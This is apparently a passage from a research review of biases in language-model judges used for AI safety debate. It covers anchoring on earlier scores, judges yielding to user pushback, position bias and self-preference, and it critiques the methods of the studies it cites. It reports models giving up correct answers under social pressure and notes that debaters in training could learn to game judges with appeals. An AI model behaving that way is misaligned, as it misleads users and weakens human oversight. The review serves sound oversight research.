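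Kumaran and colleagues point out that this is not confirmation bias, because the models gave supporting advice about the right weight and opposing advice too much, which is the reverse of biased assimilation. However, the advice was only a single letter and an accuracy figure, so the model had nothing to criticise. The students in Lord and colleagues' study also reported that their views moved apart only once they had details and criticisms to read, so these results can't rule out biased assimilation of the arguments in a debate.

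### Scores and labels from elsewhere

A judge's prompt may also include a verdict the judge didn't give. For example, a developer may ask a model to revise a rejected answer, then send the new version to a judge with the old score attached.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts contained no history, some described the text as a revision, and some also gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers picked that score at random from below the pass mark.

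The history lowered the scores of seven of the eight judges by more than the choice of texts could explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score dropped by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.3-70B's dropped by only 0.03 and Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.

Lowering a score in response to a low earlier score is not necessarily irrational. These judges had no information that the earlier scores were random, and a real low score would be some evidence that a text was weak. The effect still harms anyone who wants a second opinion, because the second judge is partly repeating the first.

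Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest that whether the model sees a low score may matter more than how low the score is. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when it saw an old score, and the first digit of its score was almost certain to be 4 whether the old score was 1.0 or 3.9. But the size of the old score did matter on the summary they used to test remedies, where each extra point raised GPT-4.1's score by about 0.27.

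They also had GPT-4.1 check 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories. An older model had labelled 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these when it couldn't see the wrong label and 25 when it could. For the messages that the older model had labelled correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a false label instead. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly without the false label, and it switched to the false label on 17 of them.

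Going by the published percentages, GPT-4.1 gave the older model's wrong label to 146 of the 222 messages when that label was hidden, and to 181 when it was shown. So about four fifths of the 181 repeated mistakes probably happened because the two models tended to make the same mistakes, and not because GPT-4.1 saw the label.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop in GPT-4.1's score for the summary from 0.43 to 0.63 points, while with a warning to disregard the history the drop was 0.46. The warning worked better on the marketing messages, where the false labels no longer lowered overall accuracy. They recommend leaving the history out unless the judge needs it.

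*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) had more success with a different procedure. Five small judge models compared two summaries of the same document. In most tests, the same model had paraphrased both summaries, so there was no good reason to prefer either. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older software. After the judge gave its verdict, the researchers told it that the labels had been the wrong way round and had it judge again.

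The judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time when they simply picked a winner, and 76% to 82% when they first considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The rate fell to between 5% and 22% with a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference, in which the judge first wrote notes on each summary, supported by quotations, without stating a preference. The judge could not edit the notes afterwards and had to base its scores and verdict on them alone.

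The low revision rate may partly come from ties. Judges that used this procedure called between 82% and 94% of unlabelled pairs equal, and a judge that calls a tie has no winner to support. But ties can't fully explain the low rate, because judges that considered the four criteria also called most unlabelled pairs equal and still changed their verdicts after the correction.

It is less clear that the labels caused the changes. When judges picked a winner directly, the swapped labels had barely influenced their verdicts, so correcting the labels should have made little difference. The judges may instead have reacted to being corrected. Tapwal and colleagues did not ask for a second verdict without new labels, which would have tested this, and they give no margins of error.

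### Objections after the verdict

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether models yield to an argument or to the person making it. They collected multiple-choice questions on which eight models disagreed. Each model then saw another model's answer in one of several ways. In one, it judged the two answers side by side. In the others, it had already given its own answer, and a user replied with the alternative. The model's own answer was right in about half of the cases, and the alternative was right in the rest.

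The table gives averages over the eight models. The last two figures in the first row come from averaging the paper's results for each model.

| How the model met the other answer | Adopted it | Gave up its own right answer | Corrected its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| User's reply, full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| User's reply, half of the reasoning | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.9% |
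| User's reply, formal, answer only | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is ..." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be ..." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

The first two rows contain the same arguments. Seven of the eight models adopted the other answer more often when it came as a reply than in a side-by-side comparison. The gap was largest for Llama-3.3-70B, at 86.0% compared with 56.5%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, at 37.6% for replies and 46.1% for side-by-side comparisons. A model's preference for its own writing could have helped its original answer in both tests.

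The models also corrected more of their mistakes when a user replied than in the side-by-side comparison, so the net effect on accuracy depends on how often the judge starts out right. Half of the initial answers here were right, and final accuracy was similar, at about 62% in the side-by-side comparison and 61% after a reply with full reasoning. If the same rates held for a judge that was initially right on 80% of the disputed questions, its accuracy would fall to 66% in the side-by-side comparison, 57% after a reply with full reasoning, and 38% after a user merely stated what the answer should be.

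That last reply was the most effective, although it gave no reasons. The formal reply with only an answer was the least effective, so wording alone changed the rate by 60 percentage points. The models may partly have been obeying, because "The answer should be C" can be read as an instruction, whereas the formal reply told the model to take its earlier analysis into account. Reasons did have some effect. Among the replies with full reasoning, another model rated the arguments in those that persuaded the models as better on average. Kim and Khashabi also found that models kept right answers more often than wrong ones under every kind of reply.

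Judges of open-ended answers behave in a similar way. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose the better of two responses to a request. The judges almost never changed their verdicts when asked the same question again or neutrally invited to reconsider, but they reversed about half of them when a follow-up message favoured the response they had rejected. Citing experts who disagreed reversed more verdicts than giving an argument. Most of the initial verdicts had matched human raters' preferences, and the judges reversed these almost as often as the others, so most reversals moved away from what the raters preferred.

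In a second test, the researchers chose which response the message would favour without regard to the judge's verdict, so the message often agreed with the verdict. Far fewer verdicts changed, but about as many moved away from the favoured response as towards it. The judges therefore sometimes dropped verdicts that the message supported, which suggests that being questioned was enough to make them change a verdict.

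The judges' stated confidence was always high, so it didn't help predict which verdicts would change. Verdicts were much more likely to flip on pairs where the two judges had disagreed before the challenge. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, confidence did predict changes of mind well, perhaps because they calculated it from the model's internal probabilities instead of asking for a number. Researchers who want to identify verdicts that are likely to change should probably use those probabilities or compare several judges.

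### Why the same models hold on and give way

These results look contradictory only if a model has one fixed level of stubbornness. The models held on when they could see their own answer and nobody objected. They gave way when a single speaker contradicted them, and did so less when they compared both answers at once. The verdicts of Dutta and Moharir's judges fit this pattern, since the judges kept them when neutrally invited to reconsider and dropped many when someone argued for the other side. (The near-perfect agreement when the researchers repeated the question is less informative, because they had turned off the randomness in the judges' output.)

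The designs therefore predict different behaviour from a debate judge, depending on what it sees before its verdict:

| What the judge sees | Closest experiment | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Both cases, without its earlier answer | Side-by-side comparison | It favours its earlier answer only as far as it still believes it |
| Both cases, with its earlier answer | Visible answer, no advice | It changes its answer less often and becomes too confident in it |
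| One case, against its answer | Opposing advice, or a user's reply | It gives up too many right answers |
| Both cases, with someone else's verdict | Earlier scores and labels | It moves towards that verdict, by an amount that varies between models |

The second row is the least certain, because no experiment here both showed the judge its earlier answer and gave it arguments from both sides. The judge might overweight the argument against its answer and yield instead. But debaters usually don't know the judge's answer. They contradict each other, so the judge reads an attack on its answer alongside a defence of it. That is closer to Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side test than to a user telling the model that it is wrong.

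Carro and colleagues' results fit the first and third rows. Their commercial judges without an induced belief rarely abandoned correct answers after debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer more often in consultancy, and panel members often switched to the majority's answer. Differences between the prompts could also explain these results.

A debate judge's situation could easily change from one row of the table to another. For example, if a developer let the losing debater appeal after the verdict, a single speaker would be contradicting the judge. Appeals would then succeed too often, and debaters in training would learn to appeal every time. Letting both sides respond to the appeal, or sending the whole debate to a new judge, should reduce this.

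Asking the judge for its opinion during the debate creates the opposite risk. Irving and colleagues proposed doing this to see whether the judge's opinion settles, but if every opinion stays in the conversation, it may settle because the judge keeps seeing its earlier answers. With a language model, the researcher can avoid this by copying the conversation after each round, asking for the judge's opinion in the copy, and continuing the debate in the original.

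### What hiding the earlier answer can fix

The same method works for the prior answer. The researcher asks for it in a separate conversation and never shows it to the judge that reads the debate. This takes little extra work and removes the extra confidence that comes from seeing the answer. It also makes a before-and-after table easier to interpret, because any remaining attachment to that answer must come from what the judge believes or from its instructions. For example, hiding the earlier answer would not have removed the belief that Carro and colleagues wrote into their judges' instructions.

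However, hiding the earlier answer makes verdicts less stable. When its answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed it about 12% of the time without any advice, so a control run without the debate is even more important here.

Hiding the judge's earlier answer can also do harm in consultancy, where the judge hears only one side. When Gemma 3 12B received opposing advice, its confidence in its first answer was 9 points too high if it could see that answer and 30 points too low if it couldn't. Seeing the answer had kept the model from overreacting to disagreement, so hiding it could make the judge easier to mislead. Hiding the answer is better suited to debate, where the opposing debater can protect the judge from overreacting.

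A researcher also can't hide an opinion that the judge forms while it is working. A judge that reasons at length may write down a preference after the first speech and then read the second with that preference already in its reasoning. Proof-Before-Preference suggests a way to avoid this, in which the judge would take notes on both debaters' arguments, with quotations, before saying which side it prefers. Tapwal and colleagues tested the procedure only on small models comparing summaries, and nobody has shown that it works for debates. It also wouldn't help if the judge's beliefs had already influenced which passages it quoted.

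## Position bias and self-preference

A judge can keep or drop its prior answer because it favours the case it reads first or the case that resembles its own writing. Depending on how the researcher arranges the debate, either bias can look like entrenchment or hide it.

### Position bias

A judge with position bias favours an option because of where it appears. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found this bias in some of the earliest language-model judges. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked the judges which of the two similar answers was better. Most judges tended to choose the answer they saw first.

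Later models have the same problem to varying degrees. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed judges pairs of responses in both orders. When the order changed, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs for a widely used set of general requests, and on 17% for harder questions with objectively correct answers. The researchers had turned off private reasoning in models that normally use it, so those judges may do better in practice. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot replies containing adverts, and an average of 31% of their decisions were inconsistent between the two orders.

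Position bias no longer reliably favours the first option. When order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's comparisons of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), the model chose the second summary 794 times and the first once.

A judge can also show little position bias on one task and much more on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no overall preference for either position in Norman and colleagues' test, but a clear one in *Tampered ML* (2026), which asked judges to choose between the original design of a machine-learning study and a version with a planted flaw. When Opus chose the original in one order and the flawed version in the other, its explanation for the right choice identified the flaw in 92% of cases. It could therefore usually find the flaw, but the order affected whether it chose correctly.

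Asking a judge the same question twice helps detect random variation but won't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when Norman and colleagues repeated a comparison, yet it had the strongest position bias of their 21 judges.

### How order can look like entrenchment

Suppose a judge always sides with the first speaker, whatever the arguments, and its prior answer is right in 120 of 200 debates. If the debater defending that answer always speaks first, the judge keeps all 200 answers, including the 80 wrong ones, and seems completely biased towards its prior answers. If that debater always speaks second, the judge changes all 200 answers, correcting the 80 wrong ones but abandoning the 120 right ones, and seems very open to persuasion.

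Showing the judge every debate in both orders exposes the problem. The table gives the share of debates in which each of three hypothetical judges keeps its prior answer.

| Judge | Prior answer's side speaks first | Prior answer's side speaks second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first speaker | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always keeps its prior answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Picks the first speaker in 40% of debates, and keeps its prior answer in 70% of the rest | 82% | 42% | 62% |

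A researcher who saw only the first column couldn't tell the first two judges apart. The third judge would seem hard to persuade in one order and fairly easy to persuade in the other.

Averaging the two orders removes the advantage of speaking first, but it also pulls the result towards 50%, which is why the third judge's average is 62% and not 70%. Researchers who give each debate a random order have the same problem. With both orders, they can correct for it. If the judge keeps a share $k_1$ of its prior answers when their side speaks first and $k_2$ when it speaks second, then order decides a share $k_1-k_2$ of the debates. In the others, the judge keeps its prior answer at a rate of:

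$$\frac{k_2}{1-(k_1-k_2)}$$

For the third judge this is 42/60, or 70%. The formula assumes that order only ever helps the first speaker. The debates that order decides are probably those in which the judge found the two cases about equally good, so the 70% may not apply to close debates.

Answer labels should be swapped as well as speaking order. Khan and colleagues found that model judges could keep choosing the answer labelled A even after the arguments had changed places. A judge with this bias might also answer "A" before the debate, and its verdict would then look like bias towards a prior answer when both choices came from the label. Reversing the labels between the two prompts would reveal this.

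*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured the side arguing for the motion even when the labels were shuffled. The paper suggests that this may resemble confirmation bias, in which the model is inclined to agree with the debate topic. But a model that tends to agree with any statement would also favour that side. Rewording the motion as its opposite would distinguish the two explanations, because a judge with a real opinion should then favour the side arguing against the reworded motion.

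### Speaking order in debates

In a simultaneous debate, neither side sees the other's argument until the round is over, so the researcher can swap the two arguments afterwards. In a sequential debate, the second speaker replies to the first and gets the last word. Swapping the speeches would put replies before the arguments they answer, so the researcher has to run the debate again with the other side opening.

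*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats. Four models debated 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. In the sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six model pairings.

Speaking last may well be an advantage, but the judge's own opinions could also explain this result. The model that opened each debate chose which answer to defend after reading a description of the judge, written to make the judge seem to disagree with the model. Openers often chose the answer such a judge would prefer, even though they had earlier favoured the other one. The real judge never received this persona and was told to be objective. If it shared the debaters' usual opinions, as another language model plausibly would,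 the opener was often defending the answer the judge already disliked.

The researchers reran each debate with the other model opening, but this doesn't always control for position bias. If both models chose the same answer when they opened, that answer went first both times.

The judge's consistency suggests that its opinions mattered. It picked the same answer in about 86% of the sequential debates on a given question, whoever was arguing. The figure was 84.5% in the simultaneous debates, where Carro and colleagues (2025) did swap the arguments. They also suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. The apparent advantage of speaking second may therefore come partly from the judge's prior answer and only look like position bias, the reverse of the worked example. Researchers could test this by assigning each answer to the opener in turn instead of letting the opener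 choose.

The evidence on people has a similar problem. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. The study mainly tested rhetorical tricks such as needless jargon, which moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. But speaking order seemed to matter more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates without tricks, the gap was larger (75% versus 32%).

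Liu and colleagues used only four stories, and the same side opened every debate about a given story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Liu and colleagues say that this balance avoided confounding, but comparing the two speaking orders also means comparing two different pairs of stories.

The four stories varied greatly in difficulty, with accuracies of 72%, 66%, 51% and 29%. Even if order had no effect, splitting them into two pairs would produce a gap of 8, 14 or 29 points, depending on the split. The observed gap of 22 points is within that range. The statistical test treats the 369 verdicts as independent, which makes the result look far more certain than four stories can justify. Running each story's debate in both orders would show whether order has an effect.

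### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference can distort a judge's verdict in a debate if one of the debaters is the same model as the judge. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often a judge prefers its own responses to another model's, but even an unbiased judge should prefer its own responses more often if they are better.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, correct for this by comparing the judge's verdicts with "gold judgments", which stand in for the responses' true quality. Suppose δ is how much better the judge's response is than its rival's, and b is the undeserved credit the judge gives itself. If σ turns these quantities into a probability of winning, then:

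$$\text{self-preference}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)\right]$$

𝔼 is the average over questions. If a response should win 70% of the time and b is 0.5, the judge prefers it about 79% of the time, so the measured bias is about nine percentage points.

In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B if anything slightly underrated its own responses. It preferred them to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, while the gold judgments favoured them 54.5% of the time. Llama preferred Qwen's responses 50.0% of the time, so comparing only the two models' judgments could make Qwen seem slightly biased towards its own responses.

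The gold judgments came from three other language models and agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 examples. They are therefore only approximate, and any preference all three models share will count as quality.

A judge that can't tell good responses from bad ones can also appear to favour its own. Chen and colleagues report a bias of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model that they compared with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Suppose Qwen's responses deserve to win 5% of the time. If it chooses at random, it will pick them 50% of the time and receive a bias score of 45 points. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites research that attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about which response is better.

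Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, reduce this problem by comparing only responses that two other models scored as roughly equal in quality. They measure self-preference as how often a judge prefers its own response whichever is shown first, minus how often it prefers a given response by another model whichever is shown first. Of 20 judges, eight favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' and three had almost no preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%.

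Position bias can hide self-preference in this test. Llama-3.2-3B chose its own response in both orders in 0.7% of pairs, and it chose other models' responses just as rarely. Its bias score was almost zero because nearly all its verdicts changed with the order of the responses.

### The medical study

A newer experiment needs no gold judgments because it compares how different judges rank the same answer. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers, which were anonymised and shown in random order. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight models favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

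Simple win rates would have been a misleading measure of self-preference because they don't account for how other judges ranked the same answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked its answers highly. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own above only 18.8%, but the other judges ranked its answers even lower.

A judge's bias in places is also limited by how highly the other judges rank its answers. Opus's bias of 0.97 places is close to the largest possible, because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers had much more room to rise.

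The ranking doesn't show which model was right either, because physicians had not finished reviewing the answers. A model's own ranking may sometimes have been more accurate than its rivals'. Models may also disagree about what makes a good medical answer. If each model writes and ranks answers by its own standard, it will favour its own answers even if it doesn't prefer them because they are its own.

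### Authorship, style or agreement

A judge might favour a debater's case because it classifies the case as its own writing, because the style is familiar, or because the case supports the answer it would have given without the debate. Only the last of these is a bias towards the judge's prior answer.

Chae and colleagues separated authorship from style by using no generated text. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But when the selections were unlabelled, the judges showed no overall preference for their own after the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. This analysis excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. An analysis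 of all ten also found no significant average preference, although individual judges varied considerably.

The researchers took selections that a judge had rated about equally and labelled each one as either the judge's "own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, regardless of who had made the selection, and all ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label. This fits the finding of Kumaran and colleagues that a model stopped sticking to its visible answer when told that another model had given it.

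The label effect was smaller when the judges rated research proposals, at about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for overall quality. It reversed for feasibility, where an "own" label slightly lowered the rating.

In the medical study, by contrast, naming the author of every answer reduced self-preference by 0.09 places. The difference may be due to the wording. A model shown a list of eight product names has to recognize its own name to identify its answer, which isn't necessary when the prompt says directly that an answer is its own. The names also identify the models that wrote the other answers, and the judge may favor some of them.

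Style probably matters as well. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both sides' responses in the same style, which reduced Llama-3.1-8B's measured bias from 18.7 points to 7.2. This is not conclusive, because the rewriting may also have brought the responses closer in quality, which would make even a judge that chose at random seem less biased.

None of these experiments directly tests whether judges favour responses that reach their own answer to a factual question. The story selections come closest, since they record a model's choices without its style, but they measure taste in stories rather than beliefs about facts. Researchers could run a better test with the medical data by checking whether GPT-5.6 Sol favours other models' answers that recommend the same treatment it does. A preference for those answers would suggest that agreement matters, while a preference for only its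 own answers would suggest that style or authorship does.

### Debates between copies of the judge

When two copies of the judge debate each other, the same model writes both cases in much the same style, so self-preference can't favour either side or be mistaken for the judge's bias towards its prior answer. Researchers could then replace one or both copies with a different model to measure self-preference separately.

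The table shows invented results for a judge that gives copies of itself some undeserved credit. In this example, the two models debate equally well and the researchers run every debate in both orders.

| Argues for the judge's prior answer | Argues against it | Prior answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the judge | Copy of the judge | 65% |
| Other model | Other model | 65% |
| Copy of the judge | Other model | 75% |
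| Other model | Copy of the judge | 53% |

When both debaters are the same model, the prior answer wins 65% of the time. The 22-point gap between the last two rows comes from self-preference. Testing only the condition in the third row would have made the judge seem too attached to its prior answer, and testing only the condition in the last row would have made it seem almost neutral.

Real debaters are rarely equally good, so part of that gap could reflect skill. Having the other model judge the same debates would help. If both judges rate the same debater higher, skill is a likely explanation, but if each favours its own copy, self-preference is more likely.

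The 65% figure doesn't prove entrenchment, since an unbiased judge would also tend to side with its prior answer when the arguments are evenly matched.

Debaters that are copies of the judge probably share its opinion, so their arguments might not be evenly matched. Carro and colleagues (2025) found that models won more debates when they defended what they believed. If that is because they argue better, the case for the judge's prior answer will tend to be stronger, and even an unbiased judge will seem biased towards it. But their judge may have shared the debaters' beliefs and favoured the answers it agreed with. Showing the same debates to judges with the opposite prior answer would help distinguish these explanations. If the debaters argue better for what they believe, those arguments should also be more persuasive to judges who start out disagreeing.
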